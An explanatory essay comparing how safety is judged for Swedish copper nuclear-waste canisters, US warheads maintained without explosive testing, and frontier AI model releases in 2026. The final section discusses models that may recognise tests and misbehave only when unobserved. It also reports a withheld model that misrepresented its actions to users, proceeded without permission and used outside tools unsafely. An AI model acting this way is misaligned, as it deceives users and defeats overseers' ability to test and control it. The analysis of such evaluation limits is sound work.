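In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in oxygen-free water gave off measurable hydrogen. Two other groups looked for the effect over the next three years but did not find it. Hultquist returned to the question in 2007 with Peter Szakálos and other colleagues. They sealed copper and water behind a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through, and reported that the hydrogen levelled off at about a thousandth of an atmosphere at 73°C, ten billion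 times the textbook value. They proposed that the copper was turning into an unidentified compound containing hydrogen and oxygen.

Their most striking evidence, published in 2009, came from two flasks that had stood for more than 15 years. The copper had visibly corroded in the flask sealed with palladium but had hardly changed in the one sealed with platinum, which holds hydrogen in. Their theory predicts this difference, because removing the hydrogen lets the reaction continue. But a slow leak of air into the palladium-sealed flask would produce the same result, and two flasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

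In 2011 Richard Becker and Hans-Peter Hermansson of Studsvik, a nuclear technology company, ran a similar test for the Swedish regulator and also detected hydrogen. A group at Uppsala University under Mats Boman, funded by SKB, used very pure copper and compared vessels with and without it. They found no hydrogen that they could attribute to continuing corrosion, and no growing layer of corroded copper. The comparison with empty vessels is important because hydrogen can also come from steel equipment or from gas already dissolved in the copper. In 2012 Pavel Korzhavyi and colleagues used calculations and experiments to search for the missing compound. They found a solid copper hydroxide, but it was less stable than the ordinary oxide and so could not drive the reaction.

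On balance, the evidence favours the textbook account. Experiments have repeatedly detected hydrogen, so something is happening in these vessels, but sustained corrosion would also produce a matching amount of corroded copper, and nobody has identified a product that would account for the hydrogen. SKB paid for the best negative experiment, which is a reason to have someone else repeat it.

SKB also made an argument that does not depend on who is right about the chemistry. Even if the reaction runs until hydrogen reaches a thousandth of an atmosphere, it can continue in a repository only as fast as hydrogen escapes through the clay. SKB calculated that the loss would then be far less than five centimetres. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on the clay, and SKB itself expects some holes to lose clay.

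### Twenty years at Äspö

SKB runs an underground laboratory in granite at Äspö, on Sweden's south-east coast. In the 1990s it buried several heated copper tubes there, surrounded by bentonite clay containing small copper samples, to see how the clay would age. It dug up one tube and its surrounding clay in 2006, after about six years, and two more in 2019, after 20 years.

SKB reported in 2020 that the copper had lost some thousandths of a millimetre on average, with deeper pits in places, and attributed the loss to air trapped in the clay at the start. Critics at the Royal Institute of Technology and the environmental group MKG thought trapped air could not explain so much corrosion. The regulator had outside specialists check the quality of SKB's work and told the government in 2021 that the results did not change its assessment.

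A made-up example shows why the two sides could read the same metal differently. Suppose a sample has lost 5 micrometres in 20 years.

| | Corrosion stopped when the trapped air ran out | Corrosion continues at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after 6 years | 5 micrometres | 1.5 micrometres |
| Loss after 20 years | 5 micrometres | 5 micrometres |
| Time to penetrate 50 millimetres | Never, by this process | 200,000 years |

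Only comparing corrosion at different dates can distinguish these histories. The Äspö packages allow this comparison in principle, but they were at different temperatures and may have started with different amounts of air. SKB had designed the experiment mainly to study clay. If SKB had buried a series of identical packages and recorded in advance how much corrosion each theory predicted at each date, both sides would have found the results more convincing.

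### The court and the regulator

SKB applied in 2011 under two laws. The Land and Environment Court at Nacka examined the application under the Environmental Code, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) examined it under the Act on Nuclear Activities. On 23 January 2018 they gave the government opposite advice.

| | Environmental court | SSM |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has SKB shown that the repository will be safe in the long term? | Does SKB have the potential to meet the requirements? |
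| Treatment of gaps | SKB must close them before the government allows the project | SKB can close them before later approvals |
| Finding on the canister | Evidence insufficient | Evidence sufficient for this step |
| Advice | Allow the project only if SKB supplies more evidence | Approve |

The court had held a five-week hearing in 2017 at which SKB, SSM and the critics from the Royal Institute of Technology appeared. It accepted SKB's evidence on the rock and the clay, but it had doubts about the copper: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting and cracking caused by sulphide, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on these processes. The Environmental Code puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and the court did not think it could leave such questions to a later review under a different law.

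SSM said that SKB "has the potential to meet the requirements", according to SKB's *Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommends approval of the Spent Fuel Repository*. The US Supreme Court had accepted much the same reasoning for Fermi 1's construction permit. In *Systemövergripande frågor* (2018), SSM judged SKB's choice of method suitable, though it thought disposal in holes several kilometres deep might prove to have some safety advantages.

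SSM and the court disagreed mostly about when SKB had to prove its case. SSM considered the disputed corrosion less important than the court did, but it did not claim that the evidence was complete. SSM's standard suits a project that faces later reviews, provided that the project can fail them. The court's standard guards against approving a project on the promise of later evidence. But critics can always propose another way for copper to corrode, and the court gave no rule for deciding when an uncertainty is small enough to accept.

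### What the government added

The government asked SKB to answer the court. In 2019 SKB submitted a report on each of the disputed processes. According to Okdiario's summary, it found no reason to expect corrosion in oxygen-free water to exceed the established predictions by enough to matter for safety. The Äspö results followed in 2020. Parliament also changed the law that year to make the state ultimately responsible for a repository after closure, which dealt with another gap the court had identified. Östhammar, the municipality that includes Forsmark, voted 38 to seven in favour.

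The Swedish government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. SKB needs SSM to approve a safety report before it digs, another before trial operation and another before routine operation, each more complete than the last. The government had first obtained more evidence on the court's questions, then accepted SSM's view that these later steps could deal with the remaining questions. It did not set a numerical test for the copper or ask the court for a new opinion on the added evidence.

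The court issued the environmental permit in October 2024. In January 2025, SKB broke ground and applied for SSM's approval to start underground work. As of June 2026, SKB was still doing only surface work, such as clearing trees and starting on a water treatment plant (Östhammars kommun, *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan*, 2026). SKB expects the repository to be ready for waste about ten years after SSM's approval.

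### Retrievability and adaptive staging

Retrievability means being able to get the waste back. Finland's construction licence required Posiva to analyse it before applying to operate the repository, as World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository* reported in 2015. Retrieval is technically possible with this design, and in 2006 SKB freed a full-size heated canister from swollen clay at Äspö. Retrieval gets harder and more expensive once the tunnels are full, and harder again after closure.

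The option to retrieve canisters is of limited use against leaks. If the forecasts are roughly right, no canister will leak while the tunnels are open, so monitoring will find nothing to act on. Retrieval is more likely to matter if scientists learn something new, for instance that Hultquist was right. But a repository that is easy to reopen is also easier for someone seeking plutonium to enter, and keeping tunnels open for access delays the sealing on which long-term safety depends.

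*One Step at a Time* (2003), a National Academies committee report requested by the Department of Energy, proposes a method for developing a repository in stages, built around the ability to go back. It contrasts this method, adaptive staging, with linear staging, in which the developer fixes the route at the start and treats each stage as a milestone to reach on schedule. In adaptive staging, the developer designs each stage to learn something, then updates the safety case, publishes the results, and decides with regulators and the public whether to continue, change the plan or return to an earlier stage. The committee recommended starting with a small pilot and keeping spare storage above ground, so that burial could stop without blocking shipments.

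Adaptive staging makes costs and dates harder to predict, and it can keep waste at the surface for longer, which has its own risks. The committee accepted less predictable costs and dates in order to avoid a large mistake. Finland's process is partly adaptive. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so no more than about 600 of the 3,300 can be underground when its updated safety case is due. But neither the government nor STUK has said which findings would make Posiva stop burying canisters or take them out.

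### Whether a later step can be refused

In Sweden, a 1977 law barred owners from fuelling new reactors until they showed how and where the waste could go with absolute safety, a standard that no forecast could meet if taken literally. In October 1978 the government refused to let the owners fuel two finished reactors because they had not found a large enough body of sound rock. The owners drilled more holes. Most of the geologists whom the nuclear inspectorate consulted thought the drilling still had not shown that such a body existed. But the inspectorate accepted the evidence, and in 1979, less than a year after the refusal, a new government let the reactors start.

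Other countries have permanently stopped repository projects even after heavy spending. In 1997 Britain refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, on which the developer had spent hundreds of millions of pounds. Germany dropped the Gorleben salt dome on geological grounds in 2020, after spending well over a billion euros. But neither site had received a construction licence or any spent fuel for disposal, and a project becomes harder to stop once it has both.

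Regulators in the current projects have delayed approvals and divided them into steps. STUK held up a nearly finished plant for two and a half years until Posiva had justified its new clay. In November 2024 SSM approved an extension to Sweden's existing repository for short-lived waste but withheld permission to build one vault until SKB supplied a detailed design. Östhammars kommun reports that the excavation had reached repository depth by March 2026. SKB therefore has a growing financial reason to want that design approved, which is the kind of pressure Justice Douglas warned about.

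Two arrangements make a refusal more credible in Finland. Reactor owners have paid into a state waste fund since 1988, according to the Finnish economy ministry (TEM 2026), so rejecting one design would not eliminate the money for disposal. The fuel can also stay in its current pools while Posiva corrects a fault. Both arrangements matter less as canisters go underground, because stopping would not settle what to do with those already buried. STUK's inspection before disposal starts is therefore its last chance to refuse without having to decide whether to dig up any canisters.

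## United States nuclear warheads: yearly assessment without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead on 23 September 1992, underground in Nevada. It has kept its warheads in service since then without a full test, so officials have to say every year whether each type is still safe and would still work. Because the halt in testing is a policy that could change, they also have to say whether a test has become necessary.

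### What replaced full tests

Before the 1992 testing moratorium, confidence in a warhead depended heavily on designers who had seen their own designs explode. In 1993 Congress and the president told the Department of Energy to preserve the designers' expertise by other means, in a programme called stockpile stewardship. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, now runs it. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two design laboratories, are responsible for the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia National Laboratories for most of the rest. Sandia can test its components under many realistic conditions, as the National Academies point out, but the design laboratories cannot, because some of the conditions they study occur only in a nuclear explosion.

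The laboratories can consult the records of about 1,000 past tests. Most of those tests measured broad results such as yield (the energy released), and designers rarely ran one close to the point of failure. The laboratories therefore depend on computer simulations, which they adjust until the results match old tests. In 2009 a National Academies committee counted four adjustable parameters that stood in for physics nobody fully understood. Experiments short of a nuclear explosion check parts of the physics, but only over a narrow range of conditions.

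Technicians also choose warheads at random each year, take them apart and test the components. The military flies mock weapons in realistic conditions. If anything looks wrong, the laboratories investigate its cause and how many warheads it affects. Suppose technicians dismantle 11 warheads of one type each year. Over two years, their chance of finding a fault that is present in a tenth of those warheads is

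1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Dismantling warheads has only a 20% chance of revealing a fault present in one in a hundred, but it is a good way to find common faults, including those caused by ageing. It is much less likely than that to reveal an original design weakness, because every warhead would look normal.

### Margins and uncertainties

In the 1990s, outsiders often could not see how the laboratories' research related to actual warheads. Partly to make this connection clear, Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a shared method in 2001, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The NNSA asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to review it. JASON's report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), explains the central idea with a petrol engine. The spark must be strong enough to ignite the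 fuel. Below that threshold the engine does not fire, and above it extra strength makes almost no difference. A condition that one stage must meet for the next to work is called a performance gate.

For each gate, analysts estimate the threshold and the lowest value they expect the system to deliver. The margin *M* is the difference between these two estimates. The uncertainty *U* combines the possible errors in both, and the laboratories call *M*/*U* the confidence ratio. The National Academies illustrate this with an electrical part that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and receives 150 volts, give or take 10:

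*M* = 150 − 100 = 50

*U* = 10 + 5 = 15

*M*/*U* = 3.3

The ratio was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes that the laboratories described to JASON. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratories changed its design, accepting a small reduction in the ratio elsewhere. QMU is most useful for ranking weak points in this way, because the ranking does not require every number to be exact.

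### How the verdict depends on *U*

Now suppose a less generous design supplies only 112 volts to a part that needs 100, leaving a margin of 12. The supply could be off by 8 volts, temperature could take away another 4, and the threshold itself is uncertain by 4. Analysts can simply add these figures, which allows for everything going wrong at once. If the errors are independent, they can instead take the square root of the sum of the squares:

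√(8² + 4² + 4²) = √96 ≈ 9.8

| How analysts calculate *U* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three figures | 16 | 0.75 |
| Take the root of the sum of squares | 9.8 | 1.22 |
| Treat each figure as one standard deviation, double it to cover two, then take the root of the sum of squares | 19.6 | 0.61 |

The circuit passes in the second row and fails in the other two, although the hardware and measurements are the same in all three. The second method is reasonable if the errors are independent, but it understates the danger if a cold day both lowers the supply voltage and raises the threshold.

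The laboratories had not settled such questions when outsiders first reviewed their methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties in different ways. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) also notes that the white paper that introduced QMU required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but did not define the word. Three years later, according to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories still had no universally accepted rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. The margin also had more than one definition. The JASON report subtracts *U* from the margin and calls the remainder *M*, so its ratio is exactly one lower than the ratio used here.

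### Why a ratio above one is not a probability

The circuit's chance of failure depends on what *U* stands for and on how often large errors occur, so a ratio above one, such as 1.22, does not necessarily mean that the circuit is almost certain to work.

| *M*/*U* | Chance of failure if *U* is one standard deviation of a normal distribution | If *U* is two standard deviations | If errors follow a distribution with very long tails (a Lorentzian with half-width *U*) |
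|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.13% | About one in a billion | 10% |

If *U* were a true upper bound on the error, any ratio above one would rule out failure. The laboratories tried to estimate such bounds, but they admitted that the estimates were uncertain and so wanted a ratio well above one. This is sensible, but it leaves the size of the extra allowance to judgment.

The National Academies committee used two hypothetical cases to show that even a correct probability of failure can mean different things. In the first, imprecise manufacturing means that 10% of the devices will fail and the rest will work (aleatory uncertainty). In the second, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that a gap in the understanding of the physics makes all of them fail (epistemic uncertainty). Using two devices instead of one raises the chance that at least one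 works from 90% to 99% in the first case, but leaves it at 90% in the second. The committee suggested that the laboratories report the two uncertainties separately, as reactor risk analysts do.

The military nevertheless wants a single probability. The Department of Energy defines a weapon's reliability as the probability that it achieves its specified yield at the target, and planners use this figure. Sandia calculates it by combining results for the weapon's parts, and the design laboratories use QMU to support their results. But according to Eardley and colleagues, an NNSA advisory council had found that the laboratories had not shown how they could, even in principle, calculate the overall probability that a warhead type would perform as designed. The published reliability figure must therefore include a good deal of expert judgment about the nuclear part.

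### Who signs the yearly assessment

President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of energy and defense told him a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but Congress made the assessment a legal requirement in 2002. The requirement is now in *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* (50 U.S.C. 2525).

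| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Directors of the three laboratories | Assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type they are responsible for; say whether a test is necessary, which tests would be useful even if unnecessary, and how ready the country is to carry one out; report on their tools and, since 2021, their confidence in them |
| Commander of US Strategic Command | Assess the weapons' military effectiveness, give a separate view on testing, and discuss alternatives if a type proves deficient |
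| Secretaries of energy and defense | Send these reports unaltered to the president, with their own conclusions |
| President | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |

A laboratory certifies a warhead once, and the certification lasts until someone withdraws it or the warhead is retired. The yearly assessment is a check on whether the type still meets the standard it met at certification, not a recertification, and the type stays in service if nobody objects.

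The law also requires each director to summarise the findings of a "red team", a group of experts from all three laboratories who challenge the technical work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) reports that red-team members can interview staff without telling management first, and that some are retired, which gives them more freedom. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments. Los Alamos and Livermore also comment on each other's drafts. A separate panel, mostly veterans of the laboratories, the military and defence contractors, advises the commander of Strategic Command.

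Few people outside this community have the necessary clearance and knowledge, so such reviews are probably the best routine check available. They are less independent than the board that reviewed Yucca Mountain, because many reviewers work or have worked for the organisations they examine. Rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore helps, but it cannot expose a mistake that both laboratories make.

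A director who thinks a test is necessary must say so in the yearly report, and the secretaries cannot remove that statement. The full cycle takes about 14 months, which is too slow for an urgent problem, but officials told GAO they would notify the secretaries, the president and Congress of such a problem immediately. The president would still decide whether to test. The law sets no ratio or probability at which a director must ask for a test, so asking depends on the director's judgment and willingness to deliver bad news.

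### What the estimates of *U* leave out

All three outside reviews supported QMU. Eardley and colleagues called it "highly promising" but found that officials, managers and scientists disagreed about whether it was mainly a statistical method or a way of managing research. GAO criticised the NNSA's management and the differences between the laboratories. For example, the NNSA had claimed that the development and use of QMU was 10% complete, but could not show how it had measured this. The NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively.

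The National Academies committee examined the estimates of *U* more closely. The laboratories had concentrated on error from uncertain inputs, varying the inputs to a simulation across plausible ranges and recording how much the output changed. This method assumes that an imperfect simulation still responds correctly to changes in its inputs. It also misses any process that the simulation leaves out or represents badly. Even the fastest computers could not run the best physics models in enough detail to eliminate numerical error, and the laboratories did not estimate that error separately. They could therefore attribute a mismatch to the physics models when numerical error had caused it, or adjust one error to hide the other.

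Comparing a simulation with old tests reveals some of these errors, but only for the devices in those tests. The committee saw no clear way to calculate how well the result would apply to an experiment that nobody had run. It concluded that experts would have to judge this for the foreseeable future, and recommended more work on the neglected errors. It did not object to the laboratories using different methods, provided that they agreed on definitions. This is a good compromise because two methods that reach the same answer are more convincing than one, but only if both laboratories define *U* the same way.

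To judge the record of the experts who make the assessment, the JASON reviewers proposed counting the past tests that surprised the people who planned them. They guessed from informal conversations that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, had been surprises. They considered this error rate acceptable and thought it was probably an overestimate for current warheads, which designers had studied more thoroughly than earlier ones. They also suggested that an outside historian make a proper count and publish it.

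A 2% error rate is less reassuring for a whole stockpile, which then consisted of nine types. If experts misjudged each type independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

The old record of predictions also comes from designers who kept learning from tests, so it cannot show how often people who have never seen a test will be wrong. A count of the wrong predictions would still be worth having, because it would compare experts' predictions with actual explosions and would not depend on a simulation.

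The JASON reviewers were impatient with the worry that a warhead might fail in a way nobody had imagined. They wrote that invoking such "unknown unknowns" would block every alternative to renewed testing. They are right that the objection applies to any method short of a test, and a test under one set of conditions would not fully answer it either. But their answer relied partly on the knowledge of older designers, most of whom have since retired.

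### How long plutonium lasts

Plutonium damages itself as it decays, so a warhead's plutonium core, or pit, might eventually stop working properly. In the early 2000s the NNSA assumed in its planning that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years, which was an argument for building a large new factory soon. Los Alamos and Livermore studied old plutonium and samples they had made to age faster. JASON reviewed the work in 2006 and concluded that most types of pit had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. The NNSA was more cautious in its announcement, giving at least 85 years for most types.

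The review greatly weakened the case for replacing pits urgently. It also gave Congress an assessment from outside the organisations that would receive the money for replacements. But the laboratories had made the measurements, so they share the credit for the new figure.

In 2019 JASON reviewed pit ageing again. It warned that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority since the earlier review, and urged the government to restore pit production as quickly as possible. It did not announce a shorter lifetime, but its warning gave people who had treated "100 years" as settled a reason to ask how well the laboratories had kept up the evidence for it.

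### Small changes or a new warhead

When parts wear out, the laboratories replace them through life extension programmes. They cannot always make exact copies, because some original production lines are gone. By 2006 the NNSA was arguing that small changes would accumulate until a warhead differed too much from its tested design. It proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, based on tested designs but with larger margins and parts that were easier to make. Sceptics answered that life extension could continue indefinitely, and that the replacement's own changes might lower confidence and make tests more likely. *Nuclear Warheads* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) describes both arguments.

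Part of the disagreement is about how uncertainties combine. For example, a gate might have a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10, and each of nine small changes might add an uncertainty of 2.

| | *U* after nine changes | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10 | 3.0 |
| Changes are independent | √(10² + 9 × 2²) ≈ 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Changes all push the same way | 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 | 1.1 |

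Nine changes hardly matter if the errors are independent, but the NNSA's fear is reasonable if the errors reinforce one another. A replacement warhead might increase *M*, but its new features would also increase *U*, perhaps by more than anyone could estimate without a test.

The National Academies committee concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs and QMU had matured. This made closeness a criterion for approval, but nobody had a way to measure it. Two designs might differ in only one dimension and still behave differently if that dimension lies near a threshold. The committee told the design laboratories to look for ways to quantify closeness and to justify their use of each old test. The team behind the chosen replacement had at least started well, by taking tested designs and increasing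 a margin while trying to control the uncertainties.

Congress refused to fund the programme for 2008 and paid for research on certification instead. The Obama administration dropped the warhead in 2009. That year a JASON review of life extension found no evidence that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification. The sceptics therefore had the stronger case at the time, but the finding is little evidence about warheads that have gone through several more decades of changes. Staying close to tested designs has remained a working principle. The NNSA has said that the W93, a new submarine warhead, will rely on previously tested nuclear components and will not need an explosive test.

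### The October 2025 statement on testing

On 29 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. This caused confusion because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Some listeners thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

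Other officials have kept open the possibility of explosive testing. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said that the United States would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and that the president would decide when. Yeaw accused China of a secret low-yield test in 2020. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that China denied the accusation and that an American think tank found no conclusive evidence of such a test. In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions.

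The yearly assessment gave no technical reason for an explosive test. Wright told the Senate in May that the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command had again found the weapons reliable. *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, quotes him as adding that the president might want a test for "other reasons". On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). As of late 2026, the president's instruction stands, but officials have announced no date or programme for an explosive test, and the government says it has no technical need for one.

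Whether a test would improve the evidence depends on the doubt it is meant to resolve. A single explosion could largely resolve whether all warheads of one type share a flaw. But one success would be weak evidence against the possibility that one warhead in ten is faulty, because a test would still succeed nine times out of ten. The JASON reviewers thought that even renewed testing could not produce enough data for confident statistics. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other countries to respond to renewed American testing with their own tests and catch up with American knowledge.

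## Frontier AI models: how release decisions are made in 2026

AI developers can test a finished model as often as they like before release, which the warhead laboratories cannot do with a warhead. But the tests don't settle the main safety question, which depends on what huge numbers of people will do with the model and how it will behave unsupervised. In late 2026 developers answer that question mostly by their own judgment, under policies they wrote themselves and a few laws that require such policies.

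### The predictions behind a release

The developer of a frontier model has to predict whether the model could give someone substantial help with, for example, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. If it could, the developer must also predict whether filters, monitoring and access limits will keep people from getting that help. Because models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, the developer has to predict whether the model will stay within what its users authorised.

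Capability tests can miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI has also explained that an agent's performance depends on its "harness", the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. Yet the company uses low scores to help rule out dangerous capabilities. This inference needs a safety margin, because a lower bound alone does not show that a model lacks a capability.

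Single-prompt tests of safeguards have a similar gap, because a model may refuse a dangerous request but answer it after a user has gradually changed the context. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this criticism in November 2026.

Misbehaviour by the model itself is even harder to test for, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic tasks and sees no serious misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, but if users then give the model a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 incidents a day. If the model recognised nine in ten of the tests and would misbehave only when it thought nobody was testing it, just 300 tests would be informative, and the developer may not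 know which ones. The bound would then rise to one in 100.

### The criteria in force

| Document | Legal force | What it requires | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Voluntary | Published reports that assess the overall risk | No acceptable probability of harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Voluntary | Safeguards that leave risks "sufficiently minimized" | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
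| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary | A safety case that a company body finds "adequate", once a model reaches a critical capability level | No acceptable probability of harm |
| European Union's Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | None; developers define their own measurable risk tiers |
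| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | Catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |

The numbers in the table define how large a harm must be to count, but unlike the reactor safety goals, they don't limit how often such a harm may happen. One developer could estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, and both could call the risk acceptable.

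Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

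Anthropic made a related change in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but under version 3 of its policy it need not pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for both provisions is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may simply take the lead. This is a serious argument about the overall danger from AI, but under these provisions the same model, with the same safeguards, could be unacceptable one month and acceptable the next because of something a competitor did.

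SB 53 makes the promises in the framework a developer publishes under the law enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for both SB 53 and the European Code. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond current legal requirements. The extra commitments are probably harder to enforce, and a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

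In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but does not license them. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### How twelve company frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of these policies comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

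Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. A company with the median score could therefore have nearly tripled it by copying what its competitors already did.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
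|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 28% |

The low ceiling in the last row matters most for acceptance criteria, because companies had little good practice to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for risks they had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often reserved the right to act "as appropriate", even on major decisions such as pausing development.

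The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. The scoring also involves subjective judgment, and Siméon Campos, who worked on the study, had helped devise the scheme on which the criteria were based. A score of 34% therefore measures how closely a document matches SaferAI's idea of a good one. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework. Its finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the total scores because anyone can check the frameworks for a limit.

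### Why developers prefer qualitative thresholds

Developers say the science does not yet support numerical limits. When Anthropic announced version 3, it said its models had come close to some of its capability thresholds and tests could not show whether they had crossed them. OpenAI says each level of capability brings new complexity, and it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control over a model as exploratory. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be pragmatic while the techniques are immature.

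These are good reasons not to publish a precise probability of catastrophe. An invented figure could mislead, as NASA's estimate of 3 in a trillion for software errors did. But a threshold can be qualitative and still be testable. "The model completed none of these ten tasks, with this much help, in the hands of this team" contains no probability of harm, and an outsider could check it. The European Code calls for measurable tiers, and SaferAI gave credit for measurable conditions, whether qualitative or quantitative. Scientific uncertainty does not explain the use of words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no condition attached.

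It doesn't fully explain the lack of a target either. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners also thought their risk estimates were too uncertain for licensing decisions, but they had already published a goal, so outsiders could compare each new estimate with it.

### GPT-6 Astra: a limited release

In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company had suspended some training and kept much of its Astra-related research on hold until the work could meet a tougher security standard. Critical, the top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold,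 it treats the model as having crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, which is appropriate when tests can only partly support that claim.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

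OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked a dangerous capability, so the release depended on the safeguards. They had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and under the company's own procedure, OpenAI's leaders decided whether they did.

Outsiders can contribute evidence to a release decision but do not make it. OpenAI's governance framework counts expert consultations and third-party evaluations as evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company had already conceded that Astra had crossed one, so the main need was for an independent check of whether the safeguards would hold.

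### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor because of what its researchers had found in testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it was not always truthful with users about what it had done (quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

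The standard here was a comparison with the previous model. This is practical because running the same tests on both models will show a decline even if nobody knows what the scores mean in absolute terms. It is also a weak limit, since a series of models that each score slightly better than the last would pass every time, however dangerous the first one was. A safe model could also fail because its predecessor was even safer.

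OpenAI both ran the tests and made the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a product that misleads its customers, so this case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to others but popular with users. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train further models from the same base. Even so, the case shows that internal tests can stop a planned release.

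### Claude Opus 5.5: a rating of "low"

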